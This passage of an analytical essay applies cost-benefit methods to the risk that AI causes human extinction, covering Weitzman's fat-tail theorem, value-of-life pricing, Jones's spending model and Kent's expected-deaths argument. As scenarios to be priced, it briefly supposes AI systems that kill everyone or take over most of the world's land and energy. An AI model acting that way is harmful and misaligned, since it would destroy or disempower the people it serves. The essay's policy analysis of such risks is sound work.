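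Millner thinks changing the utility function is the one objection that succeeds. He suggests a smooth function in which marginal utility is proportional to (ν + C/η)^(−η), where C is consumption. The constant ν keeps marginal utility finite when C is zero. In his example, with η = 4 and a very fat tail, expected marginal utility falls by a factor of about 100 million as ν rises from 0.001 to 1. Changing ν makes little difference above 1, so he proposes using values in that range.

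This gives stable answers, but with ν = 1 and η = 4, an extra dollar is worth only about 2.4 times as much to someone with nothing as to someone with today's average consumption. Most people would say that a starving person needs the dollar far more than that. If we lower ν to reflect this, the instability returns. The change of function removes the infinity, but we still need to decide how bad destitution is, and Millner accepts that this is an ethical question.

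Millner also shows that we can't settle the question just by finding that most people wouldn't pay much to avoid a remote catastrophe. Suppose each person's utility is −(0.1 + C)^(−φ), where C is consumption and a higher φ means greater aversion to risk. At zero consumption, someone with φ = 2 has a utility of −100, and someone with φ = 10 has a utility of −10 billion. If one person in a million has φ = 10 and the rest have φ = 2, that minority accounts for about 99% of the total loss. He proves that for some mixtures of people, the social loss is infinite even though each person's loss is finite. The result requires adding up different people's utilities on a common scale, and doubting that scale is at least as natural a response as letting the most cautious people decide.

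### Weitzman's answer

Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, calls infinity "a side show". He agrees that society wouldn't pay an infinite amount and that it's easy to change the model to give a finite answer. But he objects that the finite answer can be very large and depends heavily on how the model is changed. Economists who present a single figure for the cost of climate change are therefore claiming more confidence than they should.

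The critics haven't refuted this weaker claim. Pindyck's limit, Millner's constant and Weitzman's own floor all give finite answers, but each answer can vary enormously with a number we have little evidence about.

Discounting can still matter a good deal when risks have fat tails, although Weitzman had suggested that the debate about it might be secondary to the one about catastrophes. Frank reports a 2011 study by Simon Dietz, who put fat-tailed risks into a standard climate model and assumed that people could lose at most 99% of their consumption. With emissions continuing as usual, the average damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide was about $445 with a low discount rate and low risk aversion, and about $346 when both were higher. With lower emissions, the figures were $378 and $224.

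Weitzman also argues that uncertainty about the tail should make us more cautious. If a policymaker thinks a fat-tailed model and a thin-tailed model are equally likely to be right, she should lean towards the fat-tailed one, because wrongly ignoring a catastrophe is much worse than wrongly preparing for one. He compares this to fire insurance, which is worth buying even if one of two equally credible advisers says the house won't burn down. The argument is reasonable when both models are plausible. Without some limit on the losses, though, it would favour whoever described the worst disaster, a problem it shares with Pascal's wager.

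### From climate change to AI

Weitzman suggested that the theorem might apply to AI. In 2009, he included "runaway computer systems" in a list of about half a dozen dangers that might be comparable to climate change, and he repeated the suggestion in 2011. Nordhaus mentions "robotic enslavement" as a possible tail event. But neither economist models a disaster caused by AI, estimates how fat its tail would be, or calculates what we should spend to prevent it.

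Weitzman said each danger on the list might deserve its own analysis, although his intuition was that none was nearly as critical as climate change. He gave reasons in two cases. Astronomers know a lot about asteroids' orbits and how often asteroids hit us, and countless combinations of genes have already arisen in nature, which makes genetically modified crops less likely to overrun wild plants. Neither reassurance applies to AI systems more capable than people, because we have no record of earlier encounters with them and evolution hasn't tested them. In this respect, AI is closer to climate change as Weitzman saw it than to asteroids.

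But the theorem is about people who survive with almost nothing. An extra unit of consumption is enormously valuable to them because they are so poor. If everyone is dead, it is worth nothing because no one is left to use it. This is why the two columns for k = 1 in the earlier table differ. The lower figures are calculated as if people below the floor die, and the higher ones as if they survive at the floor.

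What extinction destroys is the whole value of being alive, and the model already has a number for that, namely λ. Weitzman gives an example in which λ is 1,000 and there is a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. With η = 2, the utility of being alive today is 1,000, and the risk lowers its expected value to 995. People would be equally well off with no risk and consumption of C, where:

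1,001 − 1/C = 995

This gives C = 1/6, so they should be willing to give up about 83% of their consumption to remove the risk. If λ is 100, the same calculation gives 33%. The example uses only a probability and a value for being alive, with no fat tail. Jones's model of spending on AI safety also requires a value for life.

We could apply the original theorem to extinction by treating extinction as zero consumption. With η of 1 or more and no floor, the expected loss would then be infinite even if p were one in a trillion trillion. This is the asteroid problem again, and it comes from treating death as an extreme form of poverty. A utility function that describes how much people value food and shelter doesn't measure how much they value existing, so we have to supply that value separately.

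Millner makes a related criticism of the whole debate, that it is absurd for the theorem to let a typical person's consumption fall all the way to zero without ever reducing the number of people. He prefers to measure welfare as N(U − a), where N is the population, U is average utility and a is the level of utility above which an additional life makes the world better. If everyone dies, N and welfare are both zero, so the loss for that generation is what N(U − a) would have been had they lived. This loss is finite but depends on the choice of a.

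Fat tails can still affect the probability of extinction. In a 2011 paper, Weitzman values a statistical life at about 200 years of income and supposes that 10°C of warming would kill everyone. With a high concentration of greenhouse gases and a fat-tailed distribution for warming, the probability of that much warming is about 1 in 20, so each person should be willing to pay about ten years' income to avoid the risk. With his thin-tailed distribution, the probability falls to 0.64% and the payment to about 1.3 years' income. He admits the example has many serious flaws.

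For climate change, then, we can infer from the shape of the tail how likely we are to cross a fatal threshold. AI has no equivalent of temperature that we can measure and extrapolate, so we have to estimate p in some other way.

The theorem applies more naturally to outcomes in which people survive but lose almost everything. For example, AI systems might take over most of the world's land and energy and leave people with a tiny share. The value of preventing this would depend on how little people can live on and how bad such a life would be. Dietz's limit of 99% would cover most outcomes of this kind but exclude extinction.

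If we apply the theorem to AI, we have to apply it to every other option too. Weitzman asks how we should compare the fat tail of climate change with the fat tails of possible remedies, such as nuclear power or deliberate cooling of the planet. Stopping AI might leave us more exposed to pandemics or other disasters that AI could have helped prevent. If the expected loss is infinite whether we build AI or not, we can't use the calculation to decide which is better. We can compare the two only after putting a finite value on the lives at stake.

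## Putting a price on the risk of extinction

Cost-benefit analysts can put a finite price on extinction by treating it as a risk of death that everyone bears. They multiply the expected number of deaths that a policy prevents by the value of a statistical life. They discount benefits that come years after the spending, counting a later dollar as worth less than a dollar today. The policy passes if it costs less than the discounted value of its benefits.

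The $10 billion programme that lowers p by one in a million would prevent 8,000 expected deaths, so its benefits exceed its cost if the average value of a statistical life is above $1.25 million. American agencies use values about ten times as high. But if the American government paid for the whole programme and counted only its own 330 million citizens, it would count only 330 expected deaths prevented. At $14.1 million each, these are worth about $4.7 billion, less than half the programme's cost.

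### The values American agencies use

*HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives the US Department of Health and Human Services' central value of a statistical life as $14.1 million, with a range of $6.6 million to $21.5 million. The Department of Transportation's value for 2025 is $14.2 million, according to the updated table in its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). The Environmental Protection Agency (2024) recommends $10.7 million in 2022 prices.

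Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that American agencies get these values mainly from studies of how much more employers pay for dangerous work. The studies' results vary a lot. The distribution the EPA fitted to its estimates has a standard deviation of $7.2 million, about two thirds of the mean.

Some agencies have recently become warier of these figures. In February 2026, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew its 2024 guidance on the value of a statistical life, partly because the guidance seemed to inflate benefits to justify regulation. In January, the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the deaths and illnesses that its rules on fine particles and ozone prevent (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health*, 2026). Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026)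 reports that the agency did so because the old figures suggested more certainty than it had.

That objection applies even more strongly to extinction, where the risk itself is in dispute. But if an agency prices the costs of a rule and not the lives it saves, the total includes only the costs. Putting an uncertain price on those lives at least lets people see how high the price must be for a policy to pass a cost-benefit test.

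### A lower price for tiny risks

The American judge Richard Posner applied the method to human extinction in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. One of his cases was a particle accelerator on Long Island that some people feared might destroy the Earth. Johnson (2009) sets out the calculation and criticises it in *The Black Hole Case*.

Posner valued each life at $50,000, although studies of wages suggested about $5 million. He thought people might demand almost no compensation for bearing a tiny risk, so the value per life should fall with the probability. With 6 billion people, this made extinction a loss of $300 trillion. He doubled that to $600 trillion to allow for future people, then discounted it to about $500 trillion.

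Posner put the risk at 1 in 10 million a year, or 1 in a million over the accelerator's ten-year life, so the expected cost was $500 million. He expected the accelerator to produce benefits of $2.1 billion and cost $1.7 billion. Including the risk therefore turned a net gain of $400 million into a net loss of $100 million.

Johnson objects that a death is equally bad whether it was likely or unlikely beforehand. If people demand too little for bearing tiny risks, they are making a mistake, and cost-benefit analysis is supposed to keep such mistakes out of decisions. At $5 million per life, the lives of the 6 billion people then alive would be worth $30 quadrillion. A one-in-a-million chance of losing them would have an expected cost of $30 billion, and the accelerator would fail the cost-benefit test by a wide margin.

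Johnson is right about this step. A person may sensibly ignore a one-in-a-million risk because it isn't worth the trouble of thinking about, but that reason doesn't apply to a government deciding for 6 billion people. In Posner's defence, he was trying to show that the accelerator failed even on assumptions that favoured it, and the low price was one of them.

Johnson also argues that the answer is too sensitive to its assumptions. Posner admitted that he had made up the figure of $250 million a year for the benefits. When Johnson used $350 million a year instead, and valued each life at $35,000, the loss of $100 million became a gain of $1.1 billion.

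In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007), Jason Matheny also used the value of life to argue for spending more on preventing extinction. Shulman and Thornley cite his paper as an example of mixing two standards. They think analysts who count future generations when estimating a programme's cost-effectiveness shouldn't compare the result with a threshold designed for ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which leaves those generations out.

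### The limit set by income

The value of a statistical life is a price per unit of risk, and it applies only when the total payment is small. Jones values an average American's remaining life at $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption at $56,000 a year. At that price, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000, more than most people could pay in a year.

We can calculate what they would really pay in the same way as for Weitzman's catastrophe that ends all life, with 180 in place of his 1,000. Utility is then 181 − 1/C, where this year's consumption, C, is normally 1. The most that someone would pay to remove a risk of death r is a share x of the year's consumption, where:

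x = 180r/(1 + 180r)

By the same reasoning, someone would need 180r/(1 − 180r) in extra consumption this year to accept the risk.

| Risk of death | Risk × value of life | Most they would pay to remove it | Least they would accept to bear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 0.018% of a year's consumption | 0.018% | 0.018% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 18% | 15% | 22% |
| 1 in 100 | 180% | 64% | no amount is enough |
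| 1 in 10 | 1,800% | 95% | no amount is enough |

For tiny risks, the three figures are the same, so the price per unit of risk approaches a constant, not zero as Posner supposed. For large risks, the amount people would pay is far below the simple product. Once the risk reaches 1 in 180, no payment would be enough for them to accept it, because utility on this curve has an upper limit and a single year of luxury can't make up for so much danger.

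EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation* says that the agency's rules typically lower people's risk of dying by up to 1 in 1,000 a year. A 1% risk of extinction over ten years is also about 1 in 1,000 a year, and people could spread the payments over that period. So the size of the risk isn't a serious objection to the method when p is around 1%, but it is when p is 10% or more.

Kearsley assumes that the value of a statistical life grows in proportion to income. If we made the same assumption across countries, the death of someone with a tenth of the average American income would count for a tenth as much as the death of an average-income American. A worldwide price for extinction would then depend mostly on the number of rich people.

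### Paying to avoid several catastrophes

Society faces catastrophes besides AI, and the money for preventing them all comes from the same income. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck wrote papers in 2015 and 2020 on valuing catastrophes, and the 2020 paper covers both lost consumption and lost lives. Jones notes that they use the value of a statistical life to work out how much society gains by averting a catastrophe.

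If everyone's consumption halved permanently, each person would lose one unit of utility a year on the curve above, or 40 units over 40 years without discounting. A person who died would lose 180 units. People would therefore give up about 29% of one year's consumption to remove a 1% chance of the halving, and 64% to remove a 1% chance of death.

Preventing several catastrophes can be worth less than the sum of the values of preventing each one. Suppose two separate dangers each have a 1% chance of killing everyone. Removing either one alone is worth 64% of a year's consumption, but removing both is worth only 78%. If each project costs half of a year's consumption, either is worth paying for alone, but paying for both would leave people with nothing to live on.

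The value of preventing one kind of catastrophe also depends on the risk of the other. If there is a 10% chance that nobody will be alive to spend later income, protecting that income is worth 10% less. An official who valued each project as though the other dangers didn't exist could approve too many projects.

### Jones's model of spending on AI safety

Jones begins with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back on economic activity to avoid a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. He thinks this suggests that people will give up a lot to avoid a risk of this size, though he doesn't claim that they gave up the right amount. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large.

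In his model, a typical person has an income y, spends x on safety and consumes the rest, c. At the end of a period of about ten years, AI either kills everyone or it doesn't, and the danger is then over. The person chooses x to make this as large as possible:

u(c) + (1 − p(x)) × βV

Here, u(c) is the utility of consumption during the period, V is the utility of the rest of life if humanity survives, and β discounts V because it comes later. The probability of extinction, p(x), falls as people spend more on safety.

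Another dollar of spending costs the utility that the dollar would have bought, u′(c). It also lowers p, which makes people more likely to enjoy the rest of their lives. They should keep spending until the cost and the gain are equal:

u′(c) = −p′(x) × βV

If s is the share of income that goes to safety, we can rearrange this as:

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × p × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which p falls when spending rises by 1%. It describes a relative reduction, so an effectiveness of 0.01 means that 1% more spending lowers a p of 1% to 0.9999%. The value of life is in years of consumption. Jones suggests 0.01 as a cautious guess for effectiveness, 1% for p and 180 for the value of life:

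0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

People should therefore spend about 1.8% of GDP on safety.

This calculation takes effectiveness as given, although it should change as spending rises. In the full model, Jones uses:

p(x) = (1 − φ)p₀ + φp₀e^(−ax)

Without any spending, the risk is p₀. Spending can remove at most a fraction φ of it, and a determines how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. In his baseline, p₀ is 1%, φ is one half, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. He also lowers the value of life to about 120 years of consumption, because he discounts the future and because a 40-year-old will have fewer years left when the danger arrives.

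| Change from the baseline | Share of GDP spent each year | Remaining p |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| p₀ is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| p₀ is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| The value of life is $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% | 0.56% |

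Because the inputs are so uncertain, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with random values. He drew p₀ from 0% to 2%, φ from 0 to 1, and the value of life from $5 million to $15 million, with every value in each range equally likely. The share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate ranged from 0 to 99%, and the period from 5 to 20 years. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. When he let p₀ go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP, and the share of runs in which the best level was zero fell to 12.8%.

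The zeros come from runs in which the risk is small, money does little to reduce it, or both. For example, the best spending is zero if p₀ is 0.1% and everything else stays at the baseline. It is also zero if p₀ is 1% but money can remove only a tenth of the risk. With the other values at the baseline, the best spending is zero when p₀ is below about 0.24%. This cutoff depends on the curve Jones chose for p(x). If the first few billion dollars reduced the risk much more than his formula implies, some spending would be worthwhile at a lower p₀.

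### The cost of ten years' spending

The shares of GDP in the table are too high given the values Jones puts into the model. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would cost each person about 1.6 years' income and lower p from 1% to 0.67%. If a life is worth 120 years' income, that reduction is worth only 0.4 years' income, or about a quarter of the cost.

In the March 2025 version of the paper, the equation for the best level of spending has mismatched units. It includes the effect on p of all ten years' spending but the cost of only one year.

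Including the full cost has the same effect as dividing p₀ by ten, so the best spending for a p₀ of 1% is zero. The results of 15.8% and 8.3% of GDP then apply to risks of 10% and 5%, and the minimum risk that justifies any spending rises from 0.24% to about 2.4%. The simple calculation changes too, because its 1.8% is a share of one year's GDP, or about 0.18% a year over ten years. The random runs also overstate the best spending, by an amount that depends on the length of the period.

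With this correction, Jones's case for spending a large share of GDP holds only if the risk is several percent. Some experts think it is that high. In a survey he cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. But such figures may not be estimates of p. In a similar survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, the median answer of 5% covered permanent and severe disempowerment as well as extinction.

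The other inputs vary in quality. Income comes from national statistics, and the value of a statistical life comes from people's choices about smaller risks. The discount rate and the degree of risk aversion are set at conventional values. But Jones has no data on how far spending can reduce the risk or how quickly, and his assumptions about these can change the answer from a large share of GDP to nothing.

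A year's GDP for 330 million Americans, at $85,000 a person, is about $28 trillion. In Jones's baseline, spending that much would lower p by 0.25 percentage points, which is about $11 billion for each one-in-a-million reduction. This is close to the cost of the $10 billion programme, which also failed when the American government paid for everything and counted only Americans. If safety research is much cheaper than this, it could be worth funding even when p is well below 1%.

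### A cheaper package

Shulman and Thornley assume a much lower cost. They consider a $400 billion package of measures that would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points over ten years, or $400 million for each one-in-a-million reduction. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, so their estimate covers more than extinction.

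Most of the risk estimates come from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together, these give a 17% risk of a global catastrophe over the century and about 1.85% over the next decade. Since such a catastrophe might leave up to four ninths of the world's population alive, an American's own risk of dying in one over the next decade is about 1%.

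Ord's figure for AI is the probability of an existential catastrophe, which might leave most people alive but powerless. It may therefore overstate the risk that AI kills 5 billion people. His figure for pandemics may understate the risk of that many deaths, because it excludes pandemics that kill 5 billion people but still allow humanity to recover.

Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics. Continuing the Biden administration's proposed spending for ten years would cost about $176 billion, and a network to look for new pathogens in waterways and wastewater would cost about $122 billion. The package also includes up to $10 billion for reducing nuclear risk, up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, and a larger budget for the body that implements the Biological Weapons Convention. The total is $319.6 billion, rounded up to $400 billion.

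A reduction of 0.1 percentage points in the risk would save at least 181,500 American lives on average, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each. Shulman and Thornley suppose that the government pays all the costs immediately and gets the benefits only after ten years. With a discount rate of 7% a year, the benefits fall to $646 billion, which is still more than the package's $400 billion cost. About 80% of the benefits go to Americans who are already alive, so the benefits exceed the cost even if only those people are counted.

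They consider these assumptions too cautious. With a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

The weakest input is the size of the reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley ask us to imagine many worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. That seems plausible for the package as a whole, but it is a judgement rather than a measurement. It also doesn't show how much of the reduction comes from the AI programmes.

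On the cautious assumptions, spending $10 billion on AI safety passes the cost-benefit test by itself if it lowers the probability of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. If Ord's 10% estimate is right, the risk from AI is about 1% over the decade, so the spending would need to remove only about 1/700 of that risk.

The pandemic measures may be justified even without the argument about global catastrophes. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley expect the measures to cost less than this and to lower the chance by more. Someone who thinks the risk of extinction is negligible could therefore support most of the package, but would have no such reason to support the spending on AI.

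The result also depends on how we price a life. Health researchers often use a threshold of $50,000 for each additional year of healthy life. If that is raised to $100,000 to account for inflation and growth, the package's benefits are worth $412 billion, barely more than its cost. At $50,000, the package as a whole would cost more than its benefits are worth. Shulman and Thornley reply that the threshold has no principled basis, and Kearsley values a year of healthy life at $726,000. But many people outside government regulation still use the lower figures.

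If a measure is too expensive for one country, several can share the cost. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, a $1 trillion measure that lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points isn't worthwhile for the United States alone, but it would be for a group of countries that paid for it together. The $10 billion programme likewise becomes worthwhile for Americans if other countries pay at least $5.3 billion of it.

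### A death that everyone shares

The value of a statistical life is estimated from the choices of people who face danger separately. A miner who takes a riskier job for higher pay expects her children to outlive her. If AI killed everyone, her children would die too, so she might pay much more to prevent that than to prevent her own death alone.

Some evidence suggests that people's willingness to pay depends on more than their own chance of dying. EPA notes that people often pay more for a measure that also protects others, and that they seem to pay more to avoid cancer than to avoid a fatal accident. Shulman and Thornley think that death in an engineered pandemic or a nuclear winter should also have a higher price than death on the road. None of this evidence comes from asking people about human extinction, so it doesn't show how much higher the price of extinction should be.

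The price might also be lower because, as Johnson points out, part of the harm of an ordinary death is the survivors' grief, and extinction would leave no one to grieve. He adds that American common law generally awards no damages for death itself, only for such things as the family's loss or the victim's suffering beforehand. By that standard, the price of a quick and painless extinction might be zero. Few people would accept that price, and Johnson uses the example to show that pricing extinction is an ethical question.

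Jones avoids some of this difficulty by counting only what people would pay for their own survival. The result is a minimum for anyone who also cares about their family or about humanity continuing. This approach works if dying along with everyone else is no less bad for a person than dying while others survive, which most people would probably accept.

A different objection concerns compensation. As EPA explains, a policy passes a cost-benefit test if the people who gain could in principle compensate those who lose and still be better off. If a company builds an AI that kills everyone, nobody will be left to pay or receive compensation.

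A defender of the test can reply that people get compensation for bearing a risk, not for dying. A miner who dies at work, for example, has already received higher wages for the danger. By the same reasoning, a company that imposes a risk of extinction should be able to pay everyone in advance. That may be possible for a one-in-a-million risk. For a 1% risk, the earlier table shows that no amount of extra consumption in a single year would be enough, so the gains from AI would have to last for many years and reach nearly everyone. The test also requires only that the winners could pay, not that they do, and someone who never benefits from AI would still bear the risk.

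The objection matters much less for safety programmes, because the people who lose from them are taxpayers, who give up some income but are still alive to be compensated. Cost-benefit analysis is therefore better suited to deciding how much to spend on making AI safer than to deciding whether a company may expose everyone to the risk.

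## Counting expected deaths

The Long Island accelerator that Posner tried to price was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Before it started, some people feared that it would create a "strangelet", a speck of a hypothetical form of matter that might convert everything it touched into more of itself. Johnson explains that this chain reaction would have turned the Earth into a dense, lifeless sphere about 100 metres across. In 1999, two groups of physicists reported that RHIC was safe. One was a committee that Brookhaven's director had set up, and the other was three theorists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

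Both groups had theoretical reasons to dismiss the danger, but they also looked for evidence in nature. Cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years, yet the Moon still exists and astronomers don't see stars regularly turning into strange matter. The CERN theorists used the evidence from stars to calculate that RHIC had less than a 2 in 100 million chance of quickly destroying the Earth during its planned ten years of operation.

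Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied this bound by the 6 billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. The Brookhaven committee gave several bounds, depending on its assumptions about how strangelets form and behave. The lowest corresponds to at most 0.12 expected deaths, and the highest, 1 in 100,000, to at most 60,000.

The physicists had also misread their own results. The CERN theorists wrote that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, but a risk of 2 in 100 million per decade would add up to about 63% over that time. The Brookhaven committee at first said that a bound of roughly 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", although a risk that large would mean 600,000 expected deaths. After Kent objected, the committee refined its calculations and stopped saying whether the bounds were acceptable.

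All of these figures are upper limits, not estimates. The Moon's survival shows that the risk can't be very large, but it is also consistent with zero risk, which is what the accepted theory implies. Kent suggests judging a bound by asking whether we would go ahead if the risk were exactly that high. If we wouldn't, the bound isn't enough by itself, and the case for safety has to rest on the theory.

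### The argument, premise by premise

Kent needs three premises to show that the CERN bound isn't reassuring:

- Politicians would not have authorised RHIC if it were certain to kill exactly 120 people.
- A gamble is at least as bad as the average of its possible costs.
- The cost per death is at least as high when an event kills billions of people as when it kills 120.

The last premise implies that the death of 6 billion people is at least 50 million times as bad as the death of 120. Together with the second premise, this implies that a 1 in 50 million chance of 6 billion deaths is at least as bad as 120 certain deaths. So if we wouldn't accept the 120 deaths, we shouldn't accept the risk.

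(His own formula compares the cost of N deaths with the cost of one, which isn't quite enough. But he also assumes a concave utility function, under which the cost per death never falls as the number of deaths rises, and this fills the gap.)

The first premise is plausible for a physics experiment. Kent guesses that most people would accept fewer than about ten certain deaths for the sake of RHIC. But we accept more than a million road deaths a year because we value travel, so the acceptable number of deaths depends on the benefits. Kent agrees, but replies that benefits might justify a risk without making it negligible.

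Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the American atomic bomb project, accepted much more. He reportedly said that he would have cancelled the first test if the chance of destroying the world had been above 3 in a million. With about 2.3 billion people alive at the time, a 3 in a million chance meant roughly 7,000 expected deaths. The physicist Hans Bethe thought that Compton had made the figure up. Still, someone who expected the bomb to shorten a war that was killing millions could have found 7,000 expected deaths acceptable.

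Alvaro de Rujula, who led the CERN panel, told New Scientist that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. His objection would be fair if anyone had presented the 120 deaths as a forecast, but nobody did, and without multiplying it's hard to judge whether 2 in 100 million is small enough. Kent notes that an American's chance of being killed by a shark in a given year is about the same, and few people worry about it. But a strangelet would have killed everyone, while a shark usually kills one person.

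### A comparison with radiation limits

Kent also compared the bounds with British rules for burying solid nuclear waste. The National Radiological Protection Board, which advised on radiation safety, wanted operators to keep reducing the risk of serious harm until it was below 1 in a million a year. The limit applied to the most exposed group, usually a few to a few hundred people. A typical accident would kill fewer than ten of them, and Kent took five as a representative number.

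The rule therefore treats a 1 in a million yearly chance of killing five people, or 0.000005 expected deaths a year, as the most we should tolerate. An event that kills 6 billion people would cause the same number of expected deaths at a probability of about 10^(−15) a year, or one in a million billion. He gets a lower limit, 10^(−22), when he includes future generations.

This depends on applying the limit to a whole group. British nuclear regulators also have a limit for each member of the public. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that a yearly risk of death below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable" for each person. A 1 in a million yearly chance of extinction exposes every person on Earth to that risk, but it also means 8,000 expected deaths a year. It is therefore at the edge of what is broadly acceptable for one person, but a billion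 times too high by the group standard.

A waste site's limit would also be unreasonable for the whole world, since we would have to ban cars, ladders and swimming pools. Kent responds to the objection that such strict limits would make progress impossible by saying that nobody has shown this for risks of global catastrophe. He thinks physicists could have greatly lowered the bound on RHIC's risk by doing more research beforehand. AI developers have no evidence like the Moon's survival, so they would struggle to establish a bound of 1 in 1,000, let alone 10^(−15).

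Some people involved with RHIC and CERN preferred an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural one. An asteroid 10 km across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, and people might survive the impact, so the natural risk is about 1 in a billion a year. That is a million times the radiation limit. Kent rejects the test because an unavoidable risk doesn't justify adding an avoidable one. It would be wrong for an industry to kill 10,000 people a year without their consent, even though nearly everyone alive today will die within 120 years anyway.

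### Expected deaths from AI

The table multiplies p by a population of 8 billion. The comparisons are rounded worldwide figures for recent years.

| p | Expected deaths | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8 billion | 1 | One fatal accident |
| 1 in 1 billion | 8 | About as many people as sharks kill in a year |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | About a year's deaths from terrorism |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | More than a year's deaths from malaria (600,000) |
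| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | Slightly less than a year's deaths from cancer (10 million) |
| 1% | 80 million | More than a year's deaths from all causes (about 60 million) |
| 5% | 400 million | Six or seven years' deaths from all causes |

These comparisons can mislead because p covers a stated period, while the death tolls are for one year. An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites an average forecast from the prediction platform Metaculus, as of March 2026, of a 5% chance that humanity becomes extinct or nearly so by 2100. AI accounts for about 3 percentage points of this. If we treat all of that as extinction, it comes to 240 million expected deaths, or a little over 3 million a year for the rest of the century. That is about five times as many as malaria kills each year, but a third as many as cancer does.

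Even a very low probability of extinction gives a large number of expected deaths. The number falls below one only if the probability is less than 1 in 8 billion, and that much confidence is hard to justify for a technology that nobody has built before.

### Are many deaths together worse than the same number apart?

Kent uses an analogy with insurance to support the premise that each death counts for more when more people die. People buy insurance because a dollar matters more to them when they have few left. But the last person to die in a catastrophe doesn't have a more valuable life than the first, so the analogy doesn't clearly support the premise.

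*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) describes a similar idea from Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis for nuclear power. Starr thought it worse for one person to be disabled for a year than for 365 people to be disabled for a day each. Most of us would agree, because a year of disability can make someone lose their job or home. Deaths can't accumulate in one person this way, because each person can die only once.

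A better argument for catastrophe aversion is that people depend on each other. A flood that kills 1,000 people in one town may also leave the survivors without doctors and schools, while 1,000 deaths in separate accidents around a country would not. This argument applies well to a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity, but not to extinction, which leaves no survivors to suffer such losses. Someone who thinks that extinction is worse than 8 billion separate deaths needs a different reason, such as the loss of future generations.

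However, Kent's conclusion follows even without catastrophe aversion, as long as 6 billion deaths at once are exactly as bad as 6 billion separate deaths. To reject it on this ground, we would have to think that deaths matter less when they happen all at once.

Some regulators do build catastrophe aversion into their limits. According to Koessler and colleagues, the Dutch nuclear industry limits the yearly probability of an accident that kills 10 × N people to:

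10^(−5)/N²

The probability limit is 1 in 100,000 for 10 deaths, 1 in 10 million for 100, and 1 in a billion for 1,000. Each time the number of deaths rises tenfold, the permitted probability falls a hundredfold, so the permitted expected deaths fall tenfold. They would stay constant if the limit were proportional to 1/N instead of 1/N², where N is the number of deaths.

Nobody designed this rule for extinction, but extending it to 8 billion deaths gives a limit of about 10^(−23) a year. Using N instead of N² gives about 10^(−14), so this kind of catastrophe aversion makes the limit almost a billion times stricter.

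We can also ask how many certain deaths would be as bad as a small chance of extinction. If the badness of an event is proportional to the square of the number of deaths, a 1 in a million chance of extinction is as bad as an event certain to kill 8 million people. The ordinary calculation, which doesn't square the number, gives 8,000. Squaring therefore changes the answer as much as raising p a thousandfold would in the ordinary calculation.

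Regulators also set very different limits on the risk of large accidents. In a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to 1 in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. The limits differ by a factor of 100,000, probably because they reflect what each industry could achieve as much as any view about how bad large accidents are.

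### Keeney's result

In 1980, the decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed that a concern for fairness can lead to the opposite of catastrophe aversion. Many people think it is better to spread a risk equally than to concentrate it on a few. Keeney proved that, if people's risks are independent, anyone who always prefers the more equal distribution must also prefer a gamble that kills everyone or no one to the certain death of as many people as the gamble would kill on average.

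We can see why with two people. Suppose that their independent risks of death are a and b. Then:

- the chance that nobody dies is 1 − a − b + ab
- the chance that exactly one person dies is a + b − 2ab
- the chance that both die is ab

Suppose two people face independent risks of death, a and b. The expected number of deaths is a + b. If we keep this sum fixed and make the risks more equal, the chance that both die, ab, rises. The chance that nobody dies rises by the same amount, so exactly one death becomes less likely. For example, if one person is certain to die and the other is safe, there is exactly one death. If each has a 50% risk, there is a 25% chance of no deaths and a 25% chance of two.

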